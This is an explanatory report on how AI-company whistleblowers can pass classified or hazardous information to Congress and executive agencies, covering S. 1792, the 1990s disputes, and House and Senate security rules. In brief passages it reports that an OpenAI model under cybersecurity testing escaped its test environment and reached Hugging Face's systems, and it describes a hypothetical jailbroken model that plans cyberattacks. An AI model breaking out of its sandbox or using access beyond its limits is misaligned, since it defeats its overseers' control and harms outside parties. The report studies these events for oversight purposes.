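# Safeguarding hazardous and classified material disclosed to Congress

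## What is disclosed and who can receive it

Employees of artificial intelligence companies, and sometimes the companies themselves, give the United States Congress information about the systems they build. Some of it would be harmful if it spread further, such as information about secret military work, techniques valuable to competitors, or methods for getting a model to carry out a cyberattack. Congress can use this material to write laws and oversee federal agencies. Agencies in the executive branch can use it too, and some of them employ scientists and investigators whom Congress lacks. People disagree about which of these bodies should receive it and in what form.

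AI whistleblowing became prominent in 2024. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, put nearly $2 million of equity at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns. They also objected that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, whereas the risks they feared were not yet illegal. Lawmakers have since proposed to protect such people, which raises the question of what an insider may disclose and who may receive it.

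### Four kinds of material

Classified information is material the executive branch has marked Confidential, Secret or Top Secret because its release would damage national security. Top Secret is for "exceptionally grave" damage. The rules come from Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information* (2023), only the President, the Vice President, agency heads and officials whom the President designates can classify information in the first place. The official must describe the specific harm that disclosure could do. If there is significant doubt, the official must leave the information unmarked or choose the lowest suitable level. Nobody may classify information to hide a violation of law or avoid embarrassment.

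To see classified information, a person normally needs a security clearance, which is an official finding, after a background check, that they are eligible for access up to a given level. They must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a "need to know", meaning an official reason to see that particular information, so a Top Secret clearance does not entitle its holder to read every Top Secret file. If a company adapted an AI model for an intelligence agency and tested it on the agency's network, the agency's data and the test results would carry government markings. An engineer who thought the model was failing at its task could not fully describe the failure without disclosing classified information.

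The Atomic Energy Act sets separate rules for nuclear secrets. It defines a category called Restricted Data, which covers the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons, the production of the special nuclear material that goes into them, and the use of that material to generate energy. Restricted Data is secret by statute from the moment it exists, even if no official has reviewed or marked it. The government has long read the law to cover information produced by people outside government too. If a company's safety team questions a model about warhead design and the model works out a correct detail that is not public, the transcript may therefore be Restricted Data. The team may be unable to tell, because checking the answer would require access to secret information.

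Company secrets are information a business keeps to itself because competitors would gain from it. At an AI company, the most valuable are a model's weights, the numerical values it learns in training, which let anyone who has them run the model. Training methods, product plans and internal correspondence may also be confidential. The company initially decides what to treat as secret, and its employees may disagree. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in the fall of 2026 and accused them of mishandling sensitive information, which all three dispute. Koch and two other supporters of AI whistleblowers take the researchers' side in an opinion piece, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), and point out that one of the researchers had been a contact for an outside evaluator investigating a security incident at the company. Neither account shows whether the information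 could have hurt anyone other than OpenAI.

Hazardous detail is technical information that would help someone cause serious harm, such as an unpatched software flaw or a working method for misusing a model. It may be classified, but at an AI company it usually is not. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which a routine internal test reveals that a new model, with a bit of "jailbreaking" (prompting that gets around its safeguards), will plan and execute cyberattacks that could cripple critical infrastructure. The company adds safeguards that its employees think are easy to evade, misstates the test results in public and releases the model anyway. An employee reporting this would want to show evidence, and the most persuasive evidence would be the prompts that worked. Real incidents also produce hazardous detail. In the summer of 2026,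 an OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, through a previously unknown vulnerability. Until someone fixes such a flaw, a precise description of it also shows readers how to exploit it.

A single document can belong to more than one of these categories. The test report in Bullock and Arnold's example is a company secret and contains hazardous detail, yet it would carry no government marking, however dangerous its contents. The Congressional Research Service lists the subjects that officials may classify under the executive order, including scientific and technological matters relating to national security, which would easily cover a finding about automated cyberattacks. But the government must also own the information, have produced it or have it under its control. If a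 company tests its own model on its own computers, with its own money, the results meet none of those conditions. The company can stamp the report "confidential", but that label is enforceable only through company policy and contract. The clearances, storage rules and criminal penalties designed for classified information mostly do not apply.

The government can classify results when it commissions the work or runs the tests itself, because the results are then its own. The same weakness in a model could therefore be unmarked in a company's files and marked Secret in an agency's.

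### Recipients in Congress

The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence and the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence oversee the intelligence agencies and can question them in private about a warning that involves classified work. They also control who else in Congress sees the material they hold. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026), the chair of the House committee decides on requests from other representatives after consulting the committee's senior member from the other party. A representative may get the whole file, part of it, a briefing or nothing.

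Among the other committees, the two Armed Services Committees deal with military uses of AI, and the Senate Commerce Committee oversees the department that tests advanced models. Such committees can hold hearings on a warning, subpoena documents and testimony, and write legislation. Some are more open with classified material than the intelligence committees are. Under the House Armed Services Committee's rules, any representative who asks and has the appropriate clearance and need to know can see its classified material.

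A single member can question a company or an agency, make the matter public, introduce a bill or take the warning to a committee, but cannot issue a subpoena alone. In October 2026 twenty House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asking him to protect whistleblowers and to keep a pause on the company's models until there was independent oversight (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*), but he was free to refuse. Koch cites a complaint that OpenAI had declined to tell members of Congress about other security incidents when they asked.

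A warning will often reach staff first. Aides can interview the person who brings it, judge whether it is credible and draft the letter or the hearing questions. Members of Congress have access to classified information by virtue of their office, but their aides need clearances. According to the Congressional Research Service, each House member's personal office is limited to two cleared aides. Neither aide may have access to sensitive compartmented information (SCI), which is classified intelligence kept under extra controls. These limits apply only to classified information, so an AI company employee could email an unmarked file of working jailbreaks to an uncleared aide without either of them breaking a clearance rule.

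### Recipients in the executive branch

Executive agencies can examine a model, a network or a suspect more directly than Congress can, each within its own field:

- CAISSI, the Commerce Department center that tests advanced AI models (formerly CAISI), can check whether a model does what the warning describes, provided it has access to that model.
- Intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency can compare a warning with what they know of foreign governments, for example when an employee suspects that spies are after a model's weights.
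- The Department of Energy, which is responsible for the nuclear arsenal, employs weapons scientists who can judge whether a model's answer about a warhead is correct and whether it is Restricted Data.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency can take a report of a software flaw to the product's maker, coordinate the repair and alert other users.
- The Federal Bureau of Investigation can open a criminal investigation, and the Justice Department, of which it is part, can prosecute.
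- Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal agencies, can investigate their own agency and its contractors and report to Congress, but they have little reach over an AI company that does no government work.

An employee who goes to the wrong agency may find it has no authority over the problem. The cyberattack warning in Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical could plausibly interest four of these six.

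### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The main proposal in Congress to protect people who make such reports is the Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792). It would forbid employers to fire, demote, threaten or otherwise punish a worker for reporting an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation." The first is a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire a state-of-the-art AI system. The second is a breach of federal law connected with AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Including such dangers fills the gap criticized in the 2024 letter, because a report could be protected even if the employer had broken no law. The bill would also protect former employees and independent contractors, and it would cover mistaken reports if the worker's belief was reasonable.

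Outside the company, the bill covers reports to three groups of recipients:

- the "appropriate regulatory official" or the Attorney General;
- a regulatory or law enforcement agency;
- any member of Congress or any committee of Congress.

It also covers reporting misconduct to a supervisor, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or stop it, and helping with a congressional investigation.

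Bullock and Arnold approve of limiting protected disclosures to officials and insiders. Without the limit, they argue, a disgruntled employee might pass technical secrets to competitors with impunity. They accept that the limit leaves disclosures to the media and watchdog groups unprotected. They describe the permitted recipients as "appropriate government officials", but within the executive branch the bill's wording is narrower, covering "regulatory" and law enforcement agencies. The FBI is clearly a law enforcement agency, but it is doubtful that CAISSI, a testing center, is a regulatory one, and the National Security Agency fits the description even less well. In Congress, the bill treats all 535 voting members alike, whether or not they have a cleared aide or sit on a relevant committee. So an employee might have stronger legal protection when taking a dangerous test result to any representative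 than to the federal office best equipped to repeat the test.

The bill places duties only on employers and sets no rules for how recipients must store or protect what they receive. A representative who received a working jailbreak would have no new obligation to secure it, limit who read it or tell the company about the disclosure. The bill also does not require employees to leave out hazardous detail. It protects "providing information regarding" a vulnerability, a phrase broad enough to cover both a general warning that a company's weights are poorly guarded and a step-by-step account of how to steal them.

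The bill requires that the report be a "lawful act", which limits the protection somewhat, but it does not define the term. Someone who gave classified information to an aide without a clearance would probably not be protected. It is less clear when disclosing unclassified company secrets would be protected, but a confidentiality agreement could not by itself remove the protection, because the bill's rights cannot be waived by contract. A worker who suffered retaliation could complain to the Secretary of Labor and, if no final decision came within 180 days, could generally sue in federal court. The remedies include reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensation that covers legal costs.

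Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* with two other Republicans and three Democrats on May 15, 2025, and the Senate referred it to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (U.S. Senate, 2025). The office of Senator Coons (2025), who was the leading Democratic sponsor, announced that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, were introducing a companion bill in the House, which became H.R. 3460.

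The Senate bill appears to have moved no further by December 2026. In July a legislative tracker, PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, still listed it in committee, with no hearings or other activity. In June 2026 its sponsors, Grassley and Coons, had filed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense authorization bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of a vote. They also said the amendment extended protection to contractors, though the 2025 text already covers independent contractors. By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defense bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. It is unclear what happened to the amendment.

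A third proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June with a section against retaliation and another on CAISSI, which it calls by its earlier name. Any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

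## Three views on where the material should go

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect reports to a congressional committee, a regulator or the FBI, without ranking them. Some people think congressional committees should receive the material first, because they are entitled to it and can keep it safe. Others would have an executive agency receive it first and decide what Congress sees. A compromise would give committees the warning and the evidence of what people did, but leave hazardous details with a secure custodian or with the intelligence committees alone.

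Most of these arguments developed in the 1990s, during a dispute over whether a government employee who finds wrongdoing in a secret program may tell Congress without a superior's permission. They apply fairly directly to an AI company's engineer who handles classified information under a government contract, but less well to an engineer who has an unmarked report on the company's own model, because no government official controls access to that report.

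### The case for congressional committees

Congress needs information to write laws and to supervise the executive branch. Louis Fisher, a constitutional specialist at the Library of Congress, has argued for decades that this information includes secrets. In *The Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2009* (Fisher, 2009), he told a House committee that Congress must be able to learn of waste, corruption and illegality in national security agencies as well as domestic ones. In *The Politics of Executive Privilege* (Fisher, 2004), he based the claim on the Constitution, which gives Congress the power to declare war, raise armies and maintain a navy. He argued that Congress cannot carry out those duties if the executive branch withholds the relevant information.

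Congress also cannot rely on what agency heads choose to report. In 1902 President Theodore Roosevelt forbade executive employees to try to influence legislation except through their department heads. In 1909 President Taft barred them from even answering a request from Congress without the department head's authorization. Members complained that they would hear "only one side of a case", and in 1912 Congress overrode both orders with the Lloyd-LaFollette Act, which protects the right of civil servants to give information to either house, a committee or a single member. The act does not cover employees of AI companies, but a committee that hears only from a company's executives has the same problem.

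Supporters of AI whistleblowers stress this point. Koch and his co-authors conclude that under voluntary arrangements, a company "shares only what it wants and hides the rest." They point to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI's president signed in September 2026. The accord, which President Trump called "morally binding", committed AI companies to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. OpenAI fired its three safety researchers two days after the signing. The company had also disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face only after Hugging Face announced the breach.

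A committee is independent of the agencies too. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), CAISSI had no permanent leader in November 2026 and had stopped publishing its research, and its staff were reporting to the White House. An employee whose warning embarrassed the administration might prefer to take it to a committee. But committee members have their own loyalties, and a chair from the President's party may not welcome it.

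The committees' supporters also say the committees can protect secrets. In the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Disclosure of Classified Information to Congress* (1998), the record of two hearings, the committee's Republican chairman, Richard Shelby, called the committee a "safe harbor" for employees who knew of misconduct. All its members and aides were cleared, he said, and they could investigate a complaint without exposing secrets to foreign intelligence services. An employee who went to a reporter had no such assurance. Senator Pat Roberts, a former newspaperman, agreed that access to the committee might prevent some leaks to the press. In 2012, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Bill to Strengthen Whistleblower Protections Advances*, the House Oversight Committee similarly argued that people with a safe official channel have less reason to leak anonymously.

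In its *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998* (1998), the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence wrote that intelligence employees who came to it without permission had mostly been "prudent with their disclosures". It described such visits as a "safety valve" for employees and a check on what the agencies reported officially. The committee was judging its own visitors and did not say how many there had been.

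Shelby's assurances covered one committee, which had a cleared staff and established procedures for handling secrets. Senator Carl Levin, a Michigan Democrat, would have extended access to any member or aide with the appropriate clearance and a legitimate legislative purpose. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would go further by protecting a report to any member.

The bill's sponsors stress what Congress does not know. In *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025), Grassley called whistleblowers "one of the best ways to ensure Congress keeps pace" with the industry. Coons worried that companies knew far more about their products' harms than regulators, independent researchers or the public did. Neither senator asked for Congress to be put ahead of the agencies. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower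 Protection Act* mainly discusses reports to "law enforcement and regulatory authorities" and lists Congress as one more permitted recipient. So the AI bill's supporters want Congress to be one of the bodies that may receive a warning, which is a more modest claim than the senators made in 1998.

Members of Congress sometimes accept secrecy in order to get information. Wilkinson (2026), in *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*, reported that the senior minority-party members of two House committees had requested a closed-door briefing on the use of AI in military operations. They wanted to know about vendor contracts, cybersecurity safeguards and policies on keeping documents, among other things.

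### The case for executive agencies

In 1996 a panel advising the Director of Central Intelligence had to recommend whether Richard Nuccio, a State Department official, should have access to sensitive compartmented information (SCI). Nuccio had disclosed classified information to a member of Congress. The panel asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions guide the executive branch, whether the law had allowed the disclosure.

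The Office of Legal Counsel's *Access to Classified Information* (1996) argues that the President must have "ultimate and unimpeded authority" over national security information in the executive branch, with no exception for Congress. It presumes that members of Congress are trustworthy and so do not need clearances, but says they still need an official reason to see a particular secret. Someone acting for the President must decide whether a member has such a reason; an employee may not decide it alone. The paper also argues that the Lloyd-LaFollette Act gave employees no right to hand over classified information without permission, and that Congress could not constitutionally create one.

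The executive branch relies heavily on the Supreme Court's decision in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan worked as a laborer at a base in Washington state that serviced nuclear-armed submarines. The Navy denied him a security clearance, citing his criminal convictions, his failure to disclose two of them, and his past drinking problems. He lost his job as a result and appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from dismissed federal employees. The Court held that the board had no authority to review the Navy's reasons for denying the clearance.

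Justice Harry Blackmun's opinion covered more than Egan's job. He wrote that the President's authority to control access to national security information comes primarily from the role of commander in chief and "exists quite apart from any explicit congressional grant." He also thought that deciding whom to trust with secrets took expertise, and that an outside board without it could not judge how much risk was acceptable.

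Two years after the Nuccio opinion, the Senate was considering a bill, S. 1668, to tell employees and contractors that they could give Congress classified evidence of misconduct without asking anyone. Randolph Moss, a Justice Department lawyer, opposed it in the department's *Whistleblower Protections for Classified Disclosures* (1998). He quoted John Jay, who had argued in the *Federalist Papers* that some informants would trust the President to keep their secrets but not the Senate, and still less a large popular assembly. Moss also cited the House's request in 1792 for papers on a failed military expedition. George Washington's cabinet advised him that he could refuse any whose disclosure would injure the public. Washington eventually handed over the papers, which weakens the precedent. Moss's main objection was that no general rule could anticipate every danger, so a responsible official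 had to weigh each disclosure as it arose.

Other government lawyers gave the House committee examples of what could go wrong:

- Robert McNamara, the CIA's general counsel, imagined an employee under investigation for spying. If word of the case spread through a committee, it might reach the suspect. An employee reporting a colleague's misconduct might also name secret informants who had nothing to do with it.
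- James Thessin of the State Department said a leak could have wrecked Henry Kissinger's secret talks with China, or the talks in Algiers that helped free the American hostages in Iran.
- Mark Richard of the Justice Department feared that someone might mistake a legitimate espionage investigation for wrongdoing and prompt Congress to interfere with it.

The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence found these examples "compelling", even though it rejected the constitutional claim. However, they all concern what might happen, and none describes a whistleblower's report to Congress that had done such damage.

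The constitutional claim has little bearing on most AI company material, because the Office of Legal Counsel was writing about information in the executive branch, which normally doesn't hold a company's tests of its own model. The case for sending this material to agencies depends on what they can do. If an employee discovers that a model can exploit an unpatched flaw in widely used software, the agencies can arrange a repair and test the model themselves. A committee would have to ask one of them for help, and each additional person who read the instructions for exploiting the flaw before it was repaired would add to the risk. Blackmun's point about expertise also applies, since a committee aide may not recognize which lines of a long transcript are dangerous.

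Some of the AI bill's backers also focus first on agencies. In the announcement from Senator Chris Coons's office, Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI said the bill would ensure that national security concerns "reach regulators before they spiral into preventable harm." But the need for speed does not by itself justify letting an agency decide whether Congress learns of the problem. An employee could send the technical file to the agency and a short warning to a committee on the same day.

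### Congress's answer to the constitutional claim

The Senate intelligence committee approved S. 1668 by 19 votes to 0, and in March 1998 the full Senate passed it by 93 to 1, despite a threatened veto. The House committee preferred a different bill but rejected the Justice Department's reasoning "out of hand". Its members wrote that Congress and the President share responsibility for national security. They found "no basis in law" for requiring employees to get permission before giving the intelligence committees classified information about wrongdoing. In the law enacted later that year, Congress declared that it has a "need to know" of such allegations, directly replying to the Office of Legal Counsel, which had left this judgment to the President's officials.

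Fisher, who testified before both committees, supplied much of the detailed rebuttal. He argued that the Constitution makes the President commander in chief partly to keep the armed forces under civilian control, and that nothing in the framers' debates suggests they meant to keep Congress uninformed. The President also heads the executive branch, but Congress creates the agencies and may give officials duties that the President cannot cancel.

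The lawyers had also called the President the "sole organ" of the nation in foreign affairs. Fisher traced the phrase to an 1800 House speech in which John Marshall defended President John Adams for handing a murder suspect to England under an extradition treaty. In Fisher's reading, Marshall meant that the President carries out policy made jointly with the Senate. Later, as Chief Justice, Marshall ruled that a statute on the seizure of foreign ships prevailed over a conflicting presidential proclamation.

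In this account, *Egan* decided very little about Congress. The dispute was between the Navy and the Merit Systems Protection Board, both in the executive branch. The government's brief called the issue one of "statutory construction", and nobody had asked whether the President could withhold secrets from Congress. Blackmun wrote that courts are reluctant to intrude on the executive in military and security matters "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise." Fisher took this to mean that the President's wide discretion narrows once Congress legislates. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2009), he later examined how more than 180 court decisions had interpreted *Egan* and concluded that people often misunderstood it.

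His reading of what the Court decided is persuasive, but later presidents have still relied on Blackmun's remarks about the President's constitutional authority. The Congressional Research Service notes that George W. Bush used similar language when signing several laws. Donald Trump did so in 2017, objecting to a requirement that he give Congress 30 days' notice before setting up certain highly restricted programs.

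Courts also avoided giving either branch a complete victory in a dispute over nondisclosure agreements. In 1983 President Reagan ordered employees with access to classified information to sign them. Congress prohibited spending on the agreements unless they met certain conditions, and in 1988 a federal judge held that this restriction was unconstitutional. The Supreme Court set his decision aside the following year, in *American Foreign Service Association v. Garfinkel*, and warned him not to rule on the two branches' powers unless he had to. He then dismissed the case without ruling on them.

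The other dispute more closely resembles an AI company's situation because a private business held the information. In 1976 a House subcommittee subpoenaed AT&T, the telephone company, for material on wiretaps that the government had justified on national security grounds. AT&T was willing to comply, but the Justice Department went to court to stop it, arguing that the material might become public. A trial judge ruled for the department, and an appeals court overturned the ruling. As Fisher recounts, Judge Harold Leventhal rejected the idea that the President alone could decide which security risks were tolerable. He didn't give Congress the final say either, and told the two sides to negotiate. They settled in 1978. The case suggests that the executive branch may try to intervene when a company gives Congress sensitive material, even if the company has no objection.

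The law remains unsettled. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Supreme Court has never directly addressed how far Congress may limit the President's control of classified information, and Blackmun's remarks were not part of what the Court had to decide. In *EPA v. Mink* (1973), the Court suggested that Congress could write its own classification procedures, subject to executive privilege, the President's right to keep some information confidential. Congress had already done something similar for nuclear secrets in the Atomic Energy Act. Until a court decides the matter, an employee who takes classified information to a committee without permission is relying on Congress's disputed view of the law and may lose a clearance as a result.

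### The case for dividing the material

Since the founding of the republic, officials have shared some sensitive details with Congress and withheld others. In December 1790 Thomas Jefferson, then Secretary of State, sent the House a report that touched on the possibility of buying peace with Algiers, which was endangering American trade in the Mediterranean. He asked the Speaker to treat the report as secret, and the House cleared its public galleries to receive it. The report gave members the advice of a confidential European source but withheld the source's name, which left little risk of exposure.

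Modern laws allow similar divisions, and the Department of Justice pointed to two in the National Security Act. In extraordinary circumstances, the President may limit notice of a covert action to eight people: the two parties' leaders in each house and the senior members of the intelligence committees. Intelligence agencies may also withhold details of sensitive sources and methods from those committees.

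The *Inspector General Act* of 1978 also raised the problem of how to handle reports of wrongdoing that contain material the law forbids agencies to disclose, even to Congress. A Senate committee expected the agency head to forward the report and, in rare cases, to delete the forbidden material. The agency would then tell Congress what it had deleted and why, so members would know about the deletion and could dispute it.

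Porter Goss, the Republican chairman of the House intelligence committee, made the fullest attempt to build such a system for whistleblowers. He and his colleagues asked junior and mid-level intelligence officers what would encourage them to report serious problems. The officers wanted a recognized channel inside their own agencies that would protect both their careers and the secrets involved, though software engineers might answer differently. Committee staff interviewed CIA officers at field stations, and opinions from the intelligence agencies' psychologists supported the officers' answers.

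Under the bill that Goss's committee approved in 1998, an employee would take an urgent concern to an inspector general, who would have 60 days to judge whether it appeared credible. If it did, the inspector general would pass it to the agency's head, who would have seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees. If the complaint did not reach the committees, or reached them in distorted form, the employee could approach them directly, but first had to notify the agency's head and follow instructions for making contact securely. Congress enacted a version of the bill that year. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security Whistleblowers*, the law gives intelligence whistleblowers access to Congress only through the intelligence committees.

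Goss's original bill would also have let an agency's head block a complaint in exceptional cases, provided the committees received the reasons. Moss considered the bill constitutional only because of this power. Other witnesses called it a surrender of Congress's rights, and Goss removed it. He expected agency heads to raise their worries about extremely sensitive details with the committee in person, as they already did. The main difficulty with dividing a disclosure, as this dispute shows, is that whoever separates the warning from the detail can also weaken the warning.

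This channel covers employees of intelligence contractors, so an AI company's engineer could use it to report a serious problem in classified work for the National Security Agency, but not in a model that the company had built and tested for itself. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would not create an equivalent channel for unclassified material.

The principle could still apply. In Bullock and Arnold's cyberattack example, a committee could investigate the company's false statements using the date of the test, its general result, the names of the managers who knew and the company's public statement. It would not need the prompts that produced the attacks, which CAISSI or the intelligence committees could hold. In the older examples an agency divided the material, but here the employee might have to do it alone and could misjudge what was dangerous. The company would have the expertise,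 but also an obvious reason to label embarrassing evidence as hazardous.

### Where the views part

The choice between these positions depends largely on six questions of fact and law:

- **How far do the rules reach?** Shelby promised cleared staff and established procedures for classified information. His promise is worth less to an AI company's employee if committees may treat an unmarked file like ordinary mail.
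- **How often does Congress leak?** The executive branch's lawyers assumed that wider access would bring more leaks, while Fisher maintains that the executive branch leaks more than Congress does. The comparison matters most if it separates the intelligence committees from other offices.
- **Who can be punished?** The threat of prosecution or dismissal may deter an aide or an agency scientist more than it deters an elected member.
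- **How well can each recipient resist a break-in?** A trustworthy committee is still a poor place for a working cyberattack if outsiders can get into its computers.
- **Would an agency act on a warning, and would it tell Congress?** Sending material to agencies first makes sense only if they use it. An agency that buries a complaint would strengthen the case for going to a committee directly.
- **Can anyone separate the warning from the dangerous detail?** If a committee can establish what a company did without seeing the method, dividing the material avoids much of the conflict. If the method is the only convincing proof, someone in Congress may have to see it.

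## Closed sessions, secure rooms and clearances for classified material

Congress sets most of its own rules for protecting classified information. According to the Congressional Research Service, they come from House, Senate and committee rules, custom, and informal agreements with executive officials. They govern who in Congress may see an agency's classified test showing a weakness in an AI model, and where they may see it. They do not govern who may see the company's own report on that weakness if the report has no classification marking.

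Each chamber has a security manual that defines the information it covers. The House manual covers information classified under executive orders or the Atomic Energy Act, so it includes nuclear secrets. The Senate manual covers "official information" that needs protection under a statute or executive order. Under the House manual, government labels such as "For Official Use Only" are not classifications, although documents with those labels may still be unsuitable for publication or unencrypted email.

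### Closing a session

Committees in both chambers normally meet in public and must vote to close a session. House Rule XI, clause 2(g), allows a committee to close a hearing only if a majority of its members are present and the committee decides, by a recorded vote in open session, that the testimony would endanger national security, compromise sensitive law enforcement information, or break a law or a House rule. Members may first discuss in private whether to close the hearing, so that nobody has to describe the secret in public. The vote closes the hearing for the rest of that day. Most committees can also vote to close one more day, while the Appropriations, Armed Services, Homeland Security and Intelligence committees can close up to five more consecutive days.

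Committees may adopt rules that are stricter than Rule XI but not inconsistent with it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings*. The House made an exception for its intelligence committee. Under the House Intelligence Committee's *Rules of the Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence*, two members are enough to close a hearing if one of them belongs to the minority party and votes on the motion. A business meeting still needs a majority of the committee present, and briefings are always closed.

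Senate Rule XXVI, paragraph 5(b), allows a committee to close a meeting only if a majority of its members approve this in a recorded public vote. One vote can close meetings on the same subject for up to 14 days. The permitted reasons include protecting matters that must stay secret for national defense or foreign relations, certain trade secrets, and information that another law makes confidential.

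Neither rule requires the material to be classified. A committee could close a hearing on an unmarked report about how a model attacks power-grid software, because public testimony would endanger national security. The vote to close the hearing would not make the report classified, so the committee would handle it under separate rules for unclassified evidence.

A closed House hearing may have more listeners than a witness expects. Any representative can normally attend another committee's hearing without taking part, unless the whole House votes to exclude them. The intelligence committee admits other representatives only with permission.

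### The two security offices

The Senate set up its Office of Senate Security in 1987, after a bipartisan effort that spanned two Congresses. The office approves equipment for sending classified information, provides secure rooms, processes clearances and investigates suspected violations. It published its first security manual in 1988 and last revised the manual in November 2020. The manual's terms bind all Senate employees, but not senators.

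The House had no comparable office until 2005. The Office of House Security works under the Sergeant at Arms, the chamber's chief security official. It processes clearances, runs a counterintelligence program and coordinates investigations of security breaches. Its October 2017 manual applies to all committees and members' offices, but the manual's stated purpose is to establish "recommendations" for safeguarding classified information.

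The House therefore relies more on its other rules. If a representative's office left a Secret document in an unlocked drawer, it would be ignoring a recommendation in the manual, but disclosing the contents without permission would break a House oath. The House security office also controls clearances directly, so its limits on who may hold one are hard to evade. Individual committees can add requirements, and the intelligence committee has a separate manual that its members and staff must follow.

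### Clearances and oaths

Members of Congress hold no security clearances, so no investigator checks their finances or foreign contacts before they see classified information. Every representative, officer and employee of the House who is to have access must swear an oath, once in each two-year Congress, not to disclose classified information received in House service except as the House or its rules allow. Senators take no such oath. In 1993 some members tried to require one of everyone in both chambers who wanted access, but failed.

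The House limits each member to two cleared personal aides and bars those aides from sensitive compartmented information (SCI), even if they also work part-time for a committee. The House grants no interim clearances, so a representative who hired an AI specialist to assess a classified warning would have to wait for the full background check. It also will not process clearance requests during a retiring member's last year.

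Senators may normally have two cleared personal aides as well, but the Senate allows some additions:

- one fellow or detailee (an official on loan) from an executive agency, who holds a clearance from that agency;
- one cleared system administrator;
- one more aide for a senator on the Armed Services, Foreign Relations, or Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs committee, or on the Appropriations subcommittees for defense or for the State Department and foreign operations.

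The majority or minority leader can waive these limits. The House bars members' personal aides from SCI access, but the Congressional Research Service lists no such bar for senators' personal aides.

Committees have more latitude over clearances than representatives' personal offices. Their chairs decide which positions need clearances, and full-time committee aides can qualify for access to SCI. An AI company engineer with a highly classified complaint is therefore more likely to find someone cleared to discuss it on a committee's staff than in a representative's personal office. The House Armed Services Committee narrows this gap slightly by letting each of its members designate one personal aide with a Top Secret clearance, plus an alternate, to read the committee's classified material.

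### Storage and secure rooms

Senate offices may keep Confidential and Secret documents in a safe or vault that meets federal standards. Top Secret documents need a certified safe or a stronger vault, and senators may not store them in their personal offices. Staff may not discuss anything above Secret in a personal office, and should discuss Secret and Confidential material in a secure room if they can. They may never discuss or send classified information over an open phone line or a personal computer system.

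House offices must keep classified documents in an approved safe or have an authorized person watch them directly. The House manual is stricter than the Senate's about Top Secret documents, which it says should stay in a sensitive compartmented information facility, or SCIF. A SCIF is a room that the government has certified under a standard issued by the Director of National Intelligence. Its construction makes eavesdropping difficult. Its managers control who and what goes in, and visitors leave their phones outside.

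Both chambers also give cleared staff a security briefing before they see anything classified, a refresher every year, and briefings on foreign travel and spies' methods. In the House, the Capitol Police can sweep a room for listening devices before a sensitive meeting. Neither chamber's manual shows how consistently offices follow these practices.

### How the intelligence committees differ

The House intelligence committee adopted its rules by voice vote on February 7, 2025, according to the House Intelligence Committee's *House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence Adopts 119th Congress Rules* (2025). Legis1, a political news service, reports in *House Intelligence Committee Votes to Unseal 2019 Atkinson Transcripts* that the committee amended them on March 24, 2026, but does not explain the change. The committee's own announcement of that day's meeting does not mention an amendment.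 The House provisions compared below come from the 2025 text, so the amendment may have changed some of them. The Senate provisions come from the Congressional Record's *U.S. Senate Select Committee on Intelligence Rules of Procedure* (2025).

| | House committee (rules 9 and 12 to 15) | Senate committee (rules 8 and 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Committee members' access | All classified material from any source, with exceptions for some covert actions and for limits that the executive branch requests and the chair accepts | All papers and other material from any source |
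| Staff access | A clearance, plus a strict need to know for the most restricted programs | A clearance and a need to know |
| Registry | Lists by number, and briefly describes, classified material that the executive branch provided | Numbers and identifies all classified papers in the committee's possession |
| Removing documents | Only for official committee business | Only for committee business, with return to the SCIF overnight |
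| A witness's lawyer | Needs a clearance for a classified session, with proof 24 hours ahead | The same |

An engineer at an AI company might trust one senator on the committee and distrust another who is close to the company. Because of the words "from any source", both senators may read the engineer's classified file once the committee has it. In the House, the chair may agree to restrict the file if the executive branch asks in writing, but the House rule gives a whistleblower no equivalent right to ask.

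The Senate committee must number every classified paper it holds, whoever delivered it, but the House committee's rule requires registry entries only for material from the executive branch. A contractor's employee acting alone is not obviously part of that branch, so the rule may not cover a file the employee delivers. The House committee may well register the file anyway, but the Senate's wording makes it easier to establish later that a document arrived and to account for it.

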